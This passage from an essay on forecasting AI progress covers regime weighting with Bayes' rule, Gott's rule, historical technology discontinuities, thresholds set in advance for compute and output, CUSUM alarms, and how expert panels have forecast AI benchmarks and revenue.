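Bayes' rule also compares only the regimes on the list. With a σ of 0.1, continuation would get a probability of 99 percent, even though the observed threefold growth would be nearly three standard deviations below the fourfold rate. The forecaster can guard against this by reserving 5 percent for any other rate from no growth to sixteenfold. Observing threefold growth would then raise that share to 33 percent, which would be a strong reason to look for a regime he has missed.

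Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a similar update without the arithmetic. It lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because unusually fast progress in 2025 had seemed plausible but had not appeared. That was reasonable, but METR later dated a speed-up at Anthropic to October 2025. A forecaster who had cut the weight on acceleration to zero could not have raised it again by Bayes' rule, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

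### The dispute over starting weights

One year of data may barely change the weights, so the starting weights can matter for a long time. Some forecasters give continuation a high weight even when nobody can explain the trend, because they expect new drivers to replace exhausted ones, as happened with clock speeds and transistor counts. Obstacles are easier to name in advance than the ways around them, so a forecaster who reasons from known causes tends to overestimate the obstacles.

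Others reply that a trend without a causal explanation deserves little trust. They ask which trends have continued in this way, and how often. A forecaster who extrapolated Spain's economic growth from 2009 would have done badly over the next ten years. Even if long trends consist of successive S-curves, a new curve need not begin just as the last one flattens.

A neutral starting point is a rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993. If there is no reason to think the present is a special moment in a trend's life, a trend that has lasted *n* years has a probability of n/(n + m) of lasting another *m*. For five more years, the rule gives the example's 60 percent if a trend has already lasted seven and a half years. It gives 76 percent for fourfold growth in training compute, which has lasted about 16 years, and only about 33 percent for the faster rise in Epoch's index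 since 2024.

Forecasters should then use what they know about causes to adjust the weight on each regime, as Armstrong and Collopy's tests of extrapolation suggest. But a plausible obstacle to a trend is not enough to justify an adjustment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared their forecasts of spending on the largest AI experiment with Epoch's extrapolation of past trends.

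Epoch's range for annual growth was 34 to 91 percent. The superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 implied 6 to 11 percent, and the experts' implied 6 to 20 percent. Even at 11 percent a year, spending would grow only 15-fold over those 26 years. Compute was growing much faster than its price was falling, so spending was roughly tripling each year, a rate that would produce 15-fold growth in two and a half years.

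Some participants argued that costs had been stuck near $10 million, that training data was running short and that easy money was ending. One team cited Carey's calculation, which was a good argument against tenfold annual growth but did not rule out growth far above 11 percent. Forecasters should let an obstacle reduce the weight they give to continuation of the trend only if they can estimate when it will take effect and how much it will slow growth.

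### How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, offers some evidence on how much weight to give acceleration. It looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress came. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in only five, a jump of 95 years.

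Twenty of the trends jumped ahead by more than ten years at least once. Twelve had a jump of more than 100 years that was also clearly outside the earlier pattern. Nuclear weapons put explosive power per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. By contrast, chess program ratings never jumped by ten years, and image recognition didn't either when AlexNet appeared.

In the trends AI Impacts studied, the average chance of a large, clear jump was about 0.1 percent per year, or 0.5 percent over five years. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as loose upper bounds because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. These large jumps still produced 14 percent of all the progress in the average trend. A forecaster who ignores them will usually have a good median but may have too low a mean.

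The number of jumps a forecaster finds in a trend depends on the growth law he assumes. If he expects linear or exponential growth, he finds eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships, but if he fits a hyperbola, he finds none.

A jump is also different from a change of regime, because growth may return to its old rate afterward, but the two often occur together. Grace (2020), one of the project's researchers, found a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace considers the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but it gives forecasters some reason to put more weight on acceleration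 after a jump.

The project did not look for slowdowns, so it gives no starting weight for them. For example, its count omits the nearly 4,000 years after the great Egyptian pyramids when builders produced nothing taller.

### Signs fixed in advance

A forecaster who decides what counts as evidence only after seeing the results can explain almost anything away. Writing down an observable, a threshold and a date for each regime in advance can prevent this. AI Futures Project staff found it useful to compare their 2025 forecasts with events, and the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites readers to register forecasts of this kind. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute to learn how experts would interpret evaluation results and where they disagreed.

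The next table applies the method to AI compute. Its thresholds for the largest run start from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations in July 2025. Each threshold lies midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the paths of two neighbouring regimes.

| Regime | Observable | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at about fourfold | Operations in the largest training run | 1.1 × 10²⁸ to 9 × 10²⁸ | July 2028 |
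| Slows to about twofold | Operations in the largest training run | Below 1.1 × 10²⁸ | July 2028 |
| Slows (early sign) | Capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in 2027 | Below $1 trillion | February 2028 |
| Slows (slower sign) | Worldwide capacity of very large data centres | Below 92 gigawatts | End of 2030 |
| Accelerates to about eightfold | Operations in the largest training run | Above 9 × 10²⁸ | July 2028 |
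| Accelerates (early sign) | Computing power of AI chips sold in 2027, compared with 2026 | More than fourfold | Early 2028 |

Neighbouring regimes differ by only a factor of two after one year, but by a factor of eight after three. An estimate made after three years can therefore be wrong by a factor of two and usually still fall on the right side of the threshold. The early signs are less direct, because spending and the size of the largest run can diverge, so a missed spending threshold should change the weights on the regimes without deciding between them.

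The 92-gigawatt figure is the median expert's forecast for 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Capacity was 36 gigawatts in 2024, so the forecast implies growth of only 17 percent a year. If capacity grew even more slowly, fourfold growth in compute would be hard to sustain.

For economic output, the forecaster needs averages over several years.

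| Regime | Observable | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Average growth of world output, 2027 to 2031 | 2 to 5 percent a year | End of 2032 |
| Slows | Average growth of world output, 2027 to 2031 | Below 2 percent a year | End of 2032 |
| Accelerates | Average growth of world output, 2027 to 2031 | Above 5 percent a year | End of 2032 |
| Accelerates (early sign) | Average growth of US productivity, 2027 to 2029 | Above 3 percent a year | End of 2030 |
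| Becomes explosive | World output in one year, compared with the highest earlier year | More than 15 percent higher | 2070 |

If yearly growth varies by 2 percentage points around the 3.6 percent average of 2000 to 2019, the five-year average will pass 5 percent by chance about 6 percent of the time and fall below 2 percent about 4 percent of the time.

The last threshold is the tournament's definition of transformative AI. Because it uses the highest earlier year for comparison, a rebound from a depression doesn't count. According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave a 3.75 percent chance of reaching this threshold by 2070, and experts gave 16 percent. A single threshold can also fail because the measurement is too rough to show whether it has been crossed. For example, Anthropic tested for a twofold acceleration, which fell inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

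### How long to wait before raising an alarm

A company that has to order or cancel a power station needs a rule for when to act, while a forecaster can keep adjusting weights indefinitely. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple such rule for industrial inspection, the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

In the example, the forecaster wants to detect a slowdown from fourfold to twofold growth. Each year he calculates the shortfall by subtracting the natural logarithm of actual growth from that of fourfold growth. He then subtracts an allowance of 0.35, half the difference between the logarithms of 4 and 2, and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, he resets it to zero. He raises the alarm when the sum passes a level he chose beforehand.

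The year of threefold growth has a shortfall of 0.29, less than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero. A year of twofold growth adds 0.35 to the sum. Two such years in a row take it past a level of 0.5, and three take it past a level of 1.

The table gives approximate averages for a σ of 0.5. The last column gives the factor by which an unchanged fourfold forecast would be too high when the alarm came.

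| Alarm level | Years between false alarms | Years to detect a real slowdown | Error by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 2.2 | 4.6-fold |
| 1.0 | 78 | 3.5 | 11-fold |
| 1.5 | 330 | 5.0 | 32-fold |

A higher level makes false alarms rarer but delays the alarm by years, and when the trend is fast, that delay leads to a large error. The lowest level is best if a late alarm would do great damage and a false one would be easy to reverse. Halving the noise helps more than any choice of level. With a σ of 0.25, a level of 0.5 would detect the slowdown in about two years with almost no false alarms.

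CUSUM is closely related to Bayes' rule. With a σ of 0.5, a sum of 1 means that the growth since the last reset is 16 times as likely under twofold growth as under fourfold. This ratio overstates the evidence a little, because the resets select the starting date most favourable to a slowdown. Each sum also tests for only one change, so the forecaster needs a second sum to detect acceleration.

### How expert panels have done on fast AI trends

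Data and causal arguments leave much of the weighting to judgment, so forecasters often turn to panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
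| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, individual participants did not beat a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the trend. These simple methods had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that it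 beat extrapolation.

Later expert panels also underestimated AI progress. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, but this meant solving only five of 15 problems, so the miss is less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

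Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about METR's 80 percent time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. If the 80 percent horizon grew from 1.5 hours at the three rates METR had reported for the 50 percent horizon, it would reach about 3.7, 5.8 or 11 hours by the end of the year. Both medians were slightly below the lowest of these projections, which uses the growth rate fitted to the data since 2019.

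A group that expected rapid progress did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. Their forecast was too high for the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88 percent, against an actual score of 80.9) and too low for the cybersecurity test Cybench (62 percent, against an actual score of 82).

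Even this group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion at the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion. Some of them assumed threefold growth, which would have produced only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

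Forecasters should also consider the full spread of a panel's forecasts, not just the median. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation comes from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. If those halves are shares of the variance, mixing all the experts' distributions gives a spread about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. A forecaster who copies one expert's range will therefore be too confident, even if that expert is as good as the rest.
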